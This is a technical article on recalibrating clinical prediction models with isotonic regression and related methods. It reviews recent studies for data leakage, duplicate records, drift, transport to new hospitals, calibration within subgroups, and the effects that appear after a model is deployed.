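### Measuring the change

Patients can fall into different bins before and after recalibration even if the analyst uses the same binning rule. Suppose a model trained with class weights spreads its patients over all ten equal-width bins, and recalibration moves nearly all of them into the lowest two. With fewer bins in use, the second ECE contains less noise and opposite errors within a bin can cancel more, so it could fall even if calibration had not improved. To avoid this, the analyst can group patients once, by their original scores, and use those groups for both sets of risks. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of patients' risks, so the groups still make sense afterwards. Each group has the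 same event rate both times, and only its mean predicted risk changes. The equivalent for a smoothed curve is to use the same smoothing method and span both times.

The comparison needs more than one measure, because recalibration can improve some and worsen others. The Brier score or log loss measures the overall quality of the predicted risks, the AUC shows any loss of discrimination from ties, and the calibration slope and intercept show what kind of error remains. It also helps to compare the original model's Brier score with the score from predicting the event rate for every patient, because almost any recalibration will greatly improve a model that does worse than that.

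A paired bootstrap shows how much of the change could be due to chance. The analyst redraws the test patients 2,000 times, each time calculating the measure for both the original and the recalibrated risks and recording the difference. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval for the change. The analyst uses the same redrawn patients for both versions because a sample with many hard-to-predict patients makes both look worse, and subtracting removes most of that shared variation.

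Büyükçelebi, Açak and colleagues (2026), in *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, used 2,000 bootstrap samples of 882 test children to compare their main model, an ensemble of trees, with logistic regression. The ensemble's AUC was 0.961, with an interval of 0.942 to 0.977. The difference between the two models' AUCs was 0.0003, with an interval about half as wide, from −0.0075 to 0.0095.

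For the Brier score, a simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. The change in the score is the average of each patient's new squared error minus the old one, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of patients. In the ten-patient example, cross-fitted isotonic regression raised the Brier score by 0.14, with a rough 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.28. Ten patients are therefore too few to show that the method did harm, even though the average score got much worse.

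Resampling only the test patients keeps the recalibration curve fixed, so the interval shows the uncertainty in that curve's performance, which is what a hospital needs before using it. To estimate whether isotonic regression would help in other studies of the same size, the analyst must also resample the calibration patients and refit the curve each time, which gives a wider interval. Resampling also adds chance error to the ECE, and this error cancels in the before-and-after difference only if the noise floor is about the same before and after recalibration.

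### Recalibrating on the training predictions

Fitting the recalibration to the model's own training patients can make a good model worse. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 60% for one group and 20% for another group of equal size, and both predictions are correct for new patients. Among the training patients, whose outcomes the model has partly memorised, the event rates in the two groups are 75% and 5%. Isotonic regression fitted to these patients would change 60% to 75% and 20% to 5%. For new patients, the average predicted risk would still be correct at 40%, but the model would be badly overconfident, with its calibration slope falling from 1 to 0.44.

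Yoo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MERWACS*, built a tool that uses 12 facts that need no laboratory test, such as age, weight and blood pressure, to estimate the chance that an adult over 50 has reduced kidney function. They trained a boosted-tree model on 9,534 people from US health surveys, then fitted isotonic regression to its predictions for the same people. They say they did this to prevent data leakage, where information from the test set reaches the model. Keeping the 4,085 test patients out of the fit was correct, and the test results are a fair measure of the final tool. But the recalibration used outcomes that the model had already learned from.

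On the test patients, the calibration intercept was −0.010, so the average predicted risk was almost exactly right. The slope was 0.754, with an interval of 0.673 to 0.838, so the predicted risks were too extreme, as in the example with 60% and 20%. A shortage of patients probably doesn't explain this, because 3,370 of the training patients had reduced kidney function. But Yoo and colleagues do not give the slope before isotonic regression, and boosted trees are sometimes overconfident without it, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error the recalibration caused, or whether it helped.

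They could have avoided the problem without giving up any patients by fitting isotonic regression to their cross-validation scores. They had already run ten-fold cross-validation three times to tune the model, so every training patient had a score from models that had not been trained on that patient. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A TyG–UHR-based machine learning model for screening lean MAFLD*, which develops a model for fatty liver disease in people who are not overweight.

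### A perfect test score on 1,025 heart records

*Model uncertainty quantification*, a preprint from September 2025, compares six heart disease models before and after recalibration. The models were trained on 85% of 1,025 records and tested on the other 15%, or about 154. Random forest and XGBoost scored 100% on every classification measure. Isotonic regression lowered the random forest's ECE from 0.051 to 0.011, its Brier score from 0.007 to 0.002 and its log loss from 0.056 to 0.012. Platt scaling raised the ECE of a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar training patients, from 0.035 to 0.081. The authors conclude that isotonic regression gave the most consistent gains.

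The perfect scores are a reason for doubt, because heart disease is not perfectly predictable from a short list of clinical measurements. A perfect score often means that the answers have leaked into the model. Büyükçelebi and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by adding a variable that recorded where each child felt pain, with "no pain" as one of the possible answers. The AUC rose to exactly 1.000.

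Repeated patients are a likely source of leakage in the heart data. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, matched widely used copies of a 1980s heart disease dataset to the original files. One copy on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, has 386,000 downloads and 1,025 rows, but only 302 different patients, all from the Cleveland Clinic. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* reports that a cleaned 303-record version of the Cleveland data also holds 302 different records, because two are identical. The preprint's abstract describes its data only as a structured clinical dataset, but the matching number of records makes it very likely, though not certain, that the data came from the Kaggle file.

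If duplicates were not removed before the data was split, the test set contained almost no new patients. Each patient appears an average of 3.4 times in the 1,025 rows. If each appears three or four times and the split is random, only about 2 of the 154 test records come from patients who are not in the training set, and the test set contains about 128 different patients.

Copies of test patients in the training data raise test scores most for models that can memorise individual patients. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement, which leaves out any given record about 37% of the time. If the training set has two copies of a test patient, about 86% of the trees have seen that patient and their outcome. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also warns that duplicates across a split can make a test of prediction partly a test of memorisation,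 especially for tree-based models and those that rely on nearby cases. In its experiments on general datasets, duplicates raised the AUC by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

Other results are consistent with this explanation. Pattabhi used five-fold cross-validation on the Cleveland patients without the copies and got AUCs of 0.903 and 0.911 from two versions of logistic regression. In *The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction*, Absar, Das and colleagues (2022) used the 303-record Cleveland file and a 1,025-record Kaggle file, which they took to be a combination of patients from four places. On the larger file, AdaBoost and a nearest-neighbour model were 100% accurate and a random forest was 99% accurate. On the smaller file, the nearest-neighbour model was 98% accurate and the random forest 93%. The copies make the larger file an easier test,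 whereas extra records would normally make it harder and more reliable.

Duplicates would also make the calibration results misleading. A random forest that has memorised most of its test patients can predict their outcomes with near certainty, so isotonic regression improves the test scores by pushing risks towards 0 and 1. The same curve would dangerously overstate the risk for a new patient, turning a reasonable 85% into near certainty.

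The authors probably did not fit isotonic regression to the test records themselves. The random forest separated those records perfectly, so isotonic regression fitted to them would have returned only 0s and 1s and a Brier score of exactly 0, not 0.002. But other records from the same file would also include copies of training patients, so fitting to those would cause the same problem as fitting to training predictions.

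Even without duplicates, 154 records are too few to measure these changes. The random forest's Brier score fell from 0.007 to 0.002, which cuts the total squared error from about 1.1 to 0.3, a smaller change than one confident wrong prediction would cause. The nearest-neighbour ECE rose to 0.081, about what a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread risks would get by chance on 154 patients. The improvement in naive Bayes is easier to believe because that model is too simple to memorise individual patients. Its log loss fell from 1.936 to 0.446, although its ECE fell only from 0.145 to 0.118.

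To prevent this kind of leakage, the analyst must check for identical records before splitting the data. The reporting standards in *REFORMS* (2023) also call for keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. This matters for hospital data even without copying errors, because one patient may have several admissions or scans.

### Five clinical comparisons

Five recent studies recalibrated clinical models with isotonic regression and tested the recalibrated models on a separate group of people. Ji and colleagues built their fatty liver model at a hospital in China and recalibrated it for people from a US health survey. Büyükçelebi and colleagues studied children in Türkiye with leg or foot pain. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen Thi and Nguyen Khac (2026), in *Broader factors associated with current adolescent overweight/obesity status in YRBSS 2023*, used a survey of US adolescents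 to identify those who were overweight. Lin, Lin and Chuang (2026), in *Toward practical screening of mortality risk*, predicted death within five years among US adults aged 40 or older. *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma* compares five models, two of which are in the table.

| Study | Test patients | AUC before and after | Brier score before and after | Brier score of the overall event rate | Calibration before and after |
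|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent overweight, Hoang Thanh and colleagues | about 5,344 | 0.689, 0.689 | 0.213, 0.196 | 0.217 | ECE 0.116, 0.021 |
| Lean fatty liver disease, Ji and colleagues | 1,108 | 0.826, 0.810 | 0.286, 0.109 | 0.131 | Slope 0.68 after |
| Children's lower-limb pain, Büyükçelebi and colleagues | 882 | 0.961, 0.960 | 0.057, 0.049 | 0.136 | Intercept −0.98, 0.40; slope 0.75, 0.80 |
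| Five-year mortality, Lin and colleagues | about 2,987 | 0.841 (one value) | 0.097, 0.055 | 0.059 | Intercept −1.81, −0.73; slope 0.90, 0.48 |
| Childhood asthma, random forest | 2,808 | 0.948, 0.947 | 0.072, 0.073 | 0.225 | ECE 0.016, 0.009; slope 1.15, 0.94 |
| Childhood asthma, gradient boosting | 2,808 | 0.948, 0.947 | 0.073, 0.073 | 0.225 | ECE 0.011, 0.014; slope 1.05, 0.90 |

The Brier scores improved in the first four studies and hardly changed in the asthma study, probably in large part because of rebalancing. The overweight and fatty liver models were trained on data with synthetic patients added to the rarer group, and the pain and mortality models gave extra weight to patients with the event. This distorted the predicted risks in all four studies before recalibration. The asthma researchers did not rebalance their data, and their models were already close to calibrated.

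The size of the calibration error in the mortality study is consistent with class weighting as the cause. Of the 9,957 people, 13.0% died, so giving deaths and survivors equal total weight in training would multiply the predicted odds of death by 6.7 and produce a calibration intercept of about −1.90, close to the measured −1.81. Comparing such a model before and after recalibration mostly shows how well isotonic regression undoes the weighting. A model trained without weights would be a better baseline, and it might not need recalibration.

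**Adolescent overweight.** Hoang Thanh and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to validation data from within the training set and kept 30% of the 17,814 adolescents for testing. The risks clearly became better calibrated. The ECE after recalibration was 0.021, close to the roughly 0.016 that chance alone would produce with ten equal-count bins. The risks are still not very informative, because their Brier score is only 10% better than the constant prediction's, up from 2% before recalibration.

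Their results also suggest that adjusting the intercept alone would have worked almost as well. They converted two decision thresholds from the old scale to the new one, 0.564 to 0.439 and 0.428 to 0.304. Isotonic regression divided the odds by almost the same factor at both thresholds, 1.65 at the first and 1.71 at the second. They also refitted the model without synthetic patients and found a slightly lower AUC (0.683), but they did not check the calibration of the refitted model.

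The thresholds were moved along with the risks, so recalibration made little difference to which adolescents the model flagged. Recalibration changes decisions only when the threshold is a fixed level of risk, such as the 5% in the US statin guideline. A comparison of net benefit before and after recalibration should therefore use the same threshold both times.

**Lean fatty liver disease.** Ji and colleagues randomly split 2,216 people from the US survey into two halves, fitted the recalibration on one and tested it on the other. This can show whether the curve works for other people from the same survey. The original risks were more than twice as bad as the constant prediction, partly because the model came from a different country and population. After recalibration, they were better than the constant prediction.

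The study can't show that isotonic regression was the right method. Ji and colleagues chose it over Platt scaling because it had the lower Brier score on the half used for fitting. But it could not have scored worse there, because it picks the rising curve with the lowest Brier score, and a Platt curve is also a rising curve. The Brier score was 0.094 on the fitting half and 0.109 on the other. Chance probably explains part of this gap, since two random groups of 1,108 people can easily differ by 0.01.

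Testing both isotonic regression and Platt scaling on the second half would have been a fairer comparison, and there are signs that Platt scaling might have done well. After isotonic regression the calibration slope was 0.684, with an interval of 0.540 to 0.829, so the new risks were too extreme. The AUC also fell by 0.016, which is a large drop to result from ties. The fitting half contained only about 172 people with the disease, and with so few, a two-parameter method such as Platt scaling is usually safer.

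**Children's lower-limb pain.** Büyükçelebi and colleagues fitted the recalibration within their training set of 3,526 children. The predicted odds were too high on average by a factor of 2.7 before recalibration and too low by a factor of 1.5 afterwards. The recalibrated model still failed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test (statistic 50.7, p < 0.001), mainly because of errors in the highest-risk groups. The test had five degrees of freedom, which suggests that ties among the new risks had merged its usual ten groups into seven.

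The test was right to reject the model in this case, because the intercept and slope also show errors that matter. The slope changed only from 0.75 (interval 0.63 to 0.88) to 0.80 (0.68 to 0.93). Because both values come from the same 882 children, the overlap between the intervals doesn't settle whether the slope improved, but a paired bootstrap of the difference would. A logistic regression with class weights had the same AUC as the trees and a slope of 0.94, and Büyükçelebi and colleagues note that it would need only an intercept adjustment. They advise against using the recalibrated risks as absolute risks.

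In the five-year mortality study, Lin and colleagues used one validation set of about 1,045 people both to decide when to stop adding trees and to fit isotonic regression. The first use makes the model's scores on those people slightly too good, though much less so than its scores on training patients. Only about 136 people in the validation set died within five years, which is few for isotonic regression.

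Recalibration cut the Brier score by almost half and moved the intercept closer to zero, but it also lowered the slope from a nearly ideal 0.90 to 0.48. Lin and colleagues describe this as the expected compression of the risks, but a slope below 1 means that the risks are too spread out. Before recalibration, the model mostly needed a constant subtracted from its log-odds. Isotonic regression corrected part of that error but spread the risks out too much.

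In the paper's own results, the recalibrated model still overestimated risk for the people it placed above 44%. Only 40% of them died within five years. If the model were calibrated, that share would be above 44%. By Hoessly's condition, a doctor who treated everyone above this threshold would do worse than one who treated nobody.

Part of the remaining error may come from survey weights, which make the sample match the US population. Lin and colleagues used weights to measure calibration, and about 6% of people died in the weighted data, compared with 13% in the unweighted sample. If they fitted isotonic regression without weights, they fitted it to one population and tested it on another. An analyst should use the same weights for both steps.

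**Childhood asthma.** The asthma study used separate groups for training, calibration and testing, and ten equal-count bins for every version of every model. It is unclear how the children were divided, because the methods section describes a simple 60/40 split and the three groups add up to only 9,360 of the 9,813 children. The study's design is otherwise the best of the five, and it found the smallest benefit from recalibration.

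Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of three models and raised it for the other two, with all values between 0.009 and 0.018. With 2,808 test children, much of any ECE in that range is probably noise, and the study reports no uncertainty intervals for the changes. The researchers emphasise the random forest, whose ECE fell the most, but picking the largest of five noisy changes exaggerates the benefit. The forest's intercept did also improve, from −0.174 to −0.010.

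In all five models, the AUC fell by 0.001 or 0.002 after recalibration, and the calibration slope fell slightly, to between 0.896 and 0.952. Both changes are expected when isotonic regression is applied to a model that is already well calibrated, because it creates ties, which lower the AUC, and makes the highest and lowest risks slightly too extreme, which lowers the slope. For four of the five models, the Brier score was unchanged or 0.001 worse.

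## Recalibrated models in new hospitals, later years and patient subgroups

A recalibration curve gives the event rate at each score among the patients used to fit it. Even if it passes every check on separate patients from the same hospital, it can be wrong at another hospital, a few years later, or for some patient groups at the original hospital.

### Why a recalibration curve can fail elsewhere

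The event rate at a given score depends partly on how common the event is overall. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of the event at score s = overall odds of the event × f₁(s)/f₀(s),

where f₁ and f₀ are the distributions of scores among patients with and without the event. Half of the ten invented patients had the event, so the overall odds are 1, and the block of patients 3 to 5 has odds of 1/2, a risk of 33%. At a hospital with the same two distributions but an event rate of 10%, the overall odds are 1/9. Patients with the same scores then have odds of 1/18, a risk of 5%, but the old curve would still give them 33%.

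Chen and colleagues' prevalence formula corrects this kind of error, except in the blocks where isotonic regression gave a risk of exactly 0 or 1, which no multiplier can change. Anyone who plans to move a recalibrated model to a new setting should therefore remove these 0s and 1s first.

A model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy had this kind of error. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, the AUC was 0.708 in the patients used to build the model and 0.718 in 100 others, among whom the condition was less common. In this second group, the calibration slope was 1.13, close to 1, but the intercept was −1.04, so the predicted odds were about 2.8 times too high.

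Case mix can also change the curve, even if no patient's true risk changes. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for two equally large groups of patients whose true risks are 10% and 30%. The event rate at that score is 20%, so the model looks calibrated. At a hospital where the second group is three times as large as the first, the event rate at the same score is 25%.

Hospitals also measure predictors differently. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe 40 clinicians who recorded whether women with ovarian tumours were using hormonal therapy. The share recorded as using it ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about the definition. A model that uses this predictor would give similar women different risks depending on who examined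 them.

Because several of these changes can happen together, the event rate alone is a poor guide to the correction needed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that was developed at 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The prevalence formula would have raised every patient's log-odds by 0.56. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, so the formula would have made the error worse.

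Recalibrating at the original hospital does not prevent these errors. *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction* studied patients with sepsis and heart damage. It fitted a logistic recalibration where 34.5% of patients died, then applied it unchanged to two groups with lower death rates. The calibration intercept improved from −0.64 to −0.19 in the first group (29.2% died) and from −1.50 to −1.11 in the second (23.9% died), where the predicted odds were still three times too high. The lower death rate accounts for only about half of the second group's remaining error, if the formula's assumption holds.

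### A kidney-disease model in two places

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained and tested five models on a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, known as the UCI data after the repository that hosts it. Of these patients, 62.5% had chronic kidney disease. Eniolade trained the models on 279 patients, fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 60, and tested on 61. For each model, Eniolade then took the version with the lowest ECE on the test patients and applied it unchanged to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had the disease, using records from MIMIC, a public database of hospital admissions.

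| Model | Version chosen | ECE, UCI | ECE, MIMIC | AUC, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Isotonic | 0.022 | 0.761 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | Isotonic | 0.000 | 0.753 | 0.507 |
| XGBoost | Isotonic | 0.007 | 0.680 | 0.579 |
| Support vector machine | Isotonic | 0.015 | 0.755 | 0.483 |
| Naive Bayes | Not recalibrated | 0.016 | 0.753 | 0.477 |

All five models had an AUC of 1.00 on the UCI test patients. The random forest's ECE of exactly zero suggests that isotonic regression gave every patient a risk of 0 or 1.

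The MIMIC errors are close to the largest possible for a model that overestimates everyone's risk. If a model gave all 97 patients a risk of 100%, its ECE would be 74/97, or 0.763. Eniolade names the lower prevalence as the most direct cause, but a model that gave everyone the UCI prevalence of 62.5% would have an ECE of only 0.39. Most of the models must have predicted a risk near 100% for almost every patient.

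The inputs are a more likely cause. Seven of the 24 were missing from the MIMIC data, so every patient received the typical UCI value for each. The near-chance AUCs are also strange because Eniolade defined kidney disease in MIMIC with a formula based on creatinine, which was one of the models' inputs. Ranking patients by creatinine alone should do far better than chance.

The study is weak evidence about recalibration itself. Naive Bayes, which was not recalibrated, did as badly as the other models, and the study doesn't report how the other four would have done on MIMIC without isotonic regression. The MIMIC sample is also a small demonstration set meant for testing software, and Eniolade presents the result as a stress test. The study does show that an ECE near zero on 61 patients from one hospital is almost no evidence of good calibration at another.

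### Drift over time

Calibration can also worsen at a hospital that keeps using the same model. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained several kinds of model on patients admitted to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

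EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, drifted further. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 article cites a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older and sicker, which raised their scores, while surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUC did not steadily decline.

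Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured drift in a model that predicts at triage whether a child will need a hospital bed, and tested retraining as a remedy. They used 409,307 visits to the emergency department at Perth Children's Hospital, trained the model on the first year, and simulated five years of use with ten retraining schedules. They measured calibration with the daily bed error, which compares the sum of the day's predicted risks with the number of children admitted.

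| Retraining | AUC | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave the same AUC as retraining weekly but more than twice the bed error. Without retraining, the bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, and the 2024 error was over a quarter of the roughly 38 children admitted each day. Most of the drift came after January 2022, when COVID-19 spread in Western Australia.

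Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. Williams and colleagues did not test recalibration alone, so their results don't show whether monthly recalibration would have worked as well. The reported errors are also more useful for comparing schedules than for planning beds. Even a perfectly calibrated model should be off by three or four beds on a typical day by chance alone, so the published figures probably average each week's errors before taking absolute values, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel.

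### Choosing an update and a schedule

Hospitals can update a model by adjusting its intercept, adjusting both its intercept and slope, refitting isotonic regression on recent patients, or retraining the whole model. Each successive option can correct more kinds of error but usually needs more patients with known outcomes.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared three of these options, all except isotonic regression. Their data came from US school surveys, so the results may not apply to hospital patients. They built a score from 14 survey questions in 2015 and tested it in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and the slope between 0.99 and 1.01, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four years. Changes in students' answers between 2015 and 2023 would have raised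 the average risk by 1.9 percentage points, but students who gave the same answers were less likely to report an attempt in 2023, which lowered it by about 1.0 point.

They then updated the score using 250 to 4,000 students from each new survey and tested it on other students from the same survey, repeating this 50 times. The table gives the share of repeats in which 1,000 students were enough to bring the intercept within 0.10 of zero and the slope between 0.90 and 1.10.

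| Update | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Intercept and slope | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Full refit | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |

Adjusting the intercept was the most reliable update in every survey, because the slope was already right. Refitting the full model on 250 students, of whom only 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Isotonic regression would probably also need more students than adjusting the intercept.

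Medical studies have found similar results. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. For COVID-19 survival, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) found that adjusting the intercept alone worked almost as well as adjusting both the intercept and slope.

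An isotonic refit makes sense when the calibration curve has changed shape and there are enough recent events, but it must be tested on separate patients. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) reports that a model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.058 to 0.353 on patients from 2024, and that isotonic regression reduced it to about 0. An ECE that low suggests that the researchers tested the refit on the same patients they used to fit it.

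Updating can also make a good model worse. In Ma and colleagues' 2021 survey, the original score was already well calibrated, and updating it mostly added noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) similarly found that, in simulations with a constant event rate, updated models were worse calibrated than a model that was not updated.

For this reason, some researchers update only when monitoring detects a problem. The COVID-19 model was checked on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones, and updated when the integrated calibration index passed 0.03. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) recommends that each intensive care unit fit a logistic recalibration to 6 to 12 months of its own admissions, check it every quarter, and refit when the calibration measures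 pass preset limits. Davis and colleagues also advise responding to rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates. Other models are updated on a fixed schedule, which is yearly for QRISK, the UK cardiovascular model.

The best interval between checks of a model depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. A children's hospital knows within a day whether a patient was admitted, so it can check the model every month. Complete outcomes for a model of 10-year heart attack risk take ten years to collect, and by then the patients' treatment may be out of date.

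Small hospitals may have too few events for any update. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, tests updates with 100 or 500 local patients and counts an update as failed if all patients in the local sample have the same outcome. When 3% of patients have the event, about one in twenty samples of 100 patients has no events.

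### Errors hidden inside subgroups

A good calibration plot can hide errors at a single hospital, as the two groups with a predicted risk of 20% and true risks of 10% and 30% also show. If each group has 1,000 patients, 100 in the first and 300 in the second have the event, so the overall rate is 20%. The plot has a point exactly on the diagonal, and the ECE, intercept and O:E ratio all look perfect.

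Recalibrating the score alone cannot separate the groups, because a recalibration curve g gives every patient with a score of 20% the same new risk, g(20%). Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and beta calibration all have this limit. The best single value for these 2,000 patients is 20%, which is already their score.

The error matters whenever a treatment cut-off lies between the true risks. At a 25% cut-off, doctors treat nobody, so the net benefit is 0. If they knew the true risks, they would treat the second group, and the net benefit would be 0.033 (0.15 − 0.35/3). This is equivalent to finding about 3 more patients with the event in every 100, with no unnecessary treatment.

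To find such errors, the analyst has to draw a calibration plot for each group, which takes many patients. If the true risks were 18% and 22%, it would take about 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Eniolade's study, the ECE differed by 0.15 to 0.21 between patients under 65 and older patients, but the two groups had only 55 and 42 patients. Since most of the models gave nearly everyone a risk close to 100%, the difference mainly reflects how common kidney disease was in each age group.

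Fitting a separate recalibration for each group would correct the error, but every group would need enough calibration patients. In Ma and colleagues' surveys, adjusting the intercept met their calibration standard in at least 92% of repeats when they used 2,000 students, of whom about 160 to 225 had attempted suicide. If each group needed that many, a hospital would have to collect outcomes for 40,000 patients to cover a group that makes up 5% of them, unless it recruited more from that group. Separate isotonic curves would need even more data. With 1,000 events per group and an event rate of 10%, the hospital would need 200,000 patients to cover the same group.

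A simpler compromise is to fit one curve for everybody and a separate intercept for each group. In the example, this would multiply the first group's odds by 0.44 and the second group's by 1.71, which gives the correct 10% and 30%. If the characteristic that separates the groups is known for every patient, adding it to the model may be better still, because the model can then combine it with the other inputs.

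### Four levels of calibration

In 2016, Van Calster and colleagues defined four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before, and their 2019 article *Calibration* summarises them. The last column of the table gives the simplest recalibration intended to reach each level.

| Level | What it requires | Simplest recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Intercept |
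| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | Intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Among patients with predicted risk p, a share p have the event | Isotonic regression |
| Strong | The predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values | None |

Isotonic regression is meant to produce moderate calibration, but it achieves this exactly only on the patients used for fitting. If the group is one of the model's inputs, the predictions for the 2,000 patients in the example are moderately but not strongly calibrated.

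If f(x) is the predicted risk of a patient with predictor values x, strong calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = f(x) for every x.

Van Calster and colleagues call this level "utopic" and advise against aiming for it. The PREVENT equations have ten inputs. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 1,024 combinations, and estimating the event rate in each from 100 patients would take 102,400 patients.

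Strong calibration would still not guarantee an individual's risk, because it covers only the predictors in the model. A model without the characteristic that separates the two groups could be strongly calibrated while predicting a 20% risk for everyone. A model with it would predict 10% or 30%, depending on the group, and would also be strongly calibrated. A patient in the second group would get a risk of 20% from one model and 30% from the other, and both would be correct event rates for groups that include the patient.

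### Uncertainty in one patient's risk

A predicted risk also depends on which patients happened to be in the training set. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The researchers built the model once from 40,830 patients and once from a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. They resampled each dataset 10,000 times, refitted the model each time, and recorded how much the predicted risks of the same five people changed. With the small sample, one person's predicted risk was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

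Recalibration can't narrow this interval much. It might establish that 24% of patients with a predicted risk of 24% die, but it can't show whether this person is more like the patients at 8% or those at 58%. The confidence interval around a calibration curve has the same limit. In a breast cancer example from the same article, the interval for patients with a predicted risk of 80% was 78% to 100%, which describes the group's recurrence rate, not the range of risks within the group.

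Accounting for uncertainty can change the best single estimate of a patient's risk. For one man considering a prostate biopsy, the model's equation gave a risk of 5.1%, above his personal cut-off of 5%, but the average over the refitted models was 4.7%, which would favour no biopsy. Riley and colleagues want developers to publish this uncertainty, but they don't think doctors should always discuss it with patients.

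### Calibration after doctors start using the model

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to check it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 6% risk of heart attack for a group of untreated people, and doctors give them all a statin that cuts the risk by a quarter. Only 4.5% have a heart attack, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrated the model to these outcomes, it would predict a 4.5% risk for similar people. That is below the guideline's 5% cut-off, so they might not be offered the statin that lowered the first group's risk.

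The opposite case is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner but benefit more from radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most. The survival rates in this table are invented. In the example, both kinds of tumour are equally common, and the hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

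| Tumour | Predicted survival | Actual survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Actual survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A calibration plot would show a change, because patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive only 20% of the time. But a hospital that treated this as ordinary drift would recalibrate the prediction to 20%. The model would then be well calibrated and have a higher AUC than before, while the hospital kept withholding an effective treatment.

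Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. Their proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no input, used at a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. If the model leads doctors to treat one group and not the other, it must predict different risks for the two groups. Calibration then means that each group's event rate equals its predicted risk both before and after deployment, so neither rate has changed. Therefore, in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect on the event rate.

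Real models have many inputs, a case van Amsterdam and colleagues leave for future work. With more inputs, a calibration plot could stay the same even if some patients' outcomes improved and others' worsened. For example, if the new treatment prevented events in some patients with a predicted risk of 20% and caused as many in others with that predicted risk, the group's event rate would still be 20%.

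Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model's effect on patients directly, ideally in a cluster randomised trial that compares the outcomes of patients whose caregivers have the model with those of patients whose caregivers don't. They also prefer that models used to choose treatments predict each patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Such a model would have predicted 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for the patients with fast-growing tumours.
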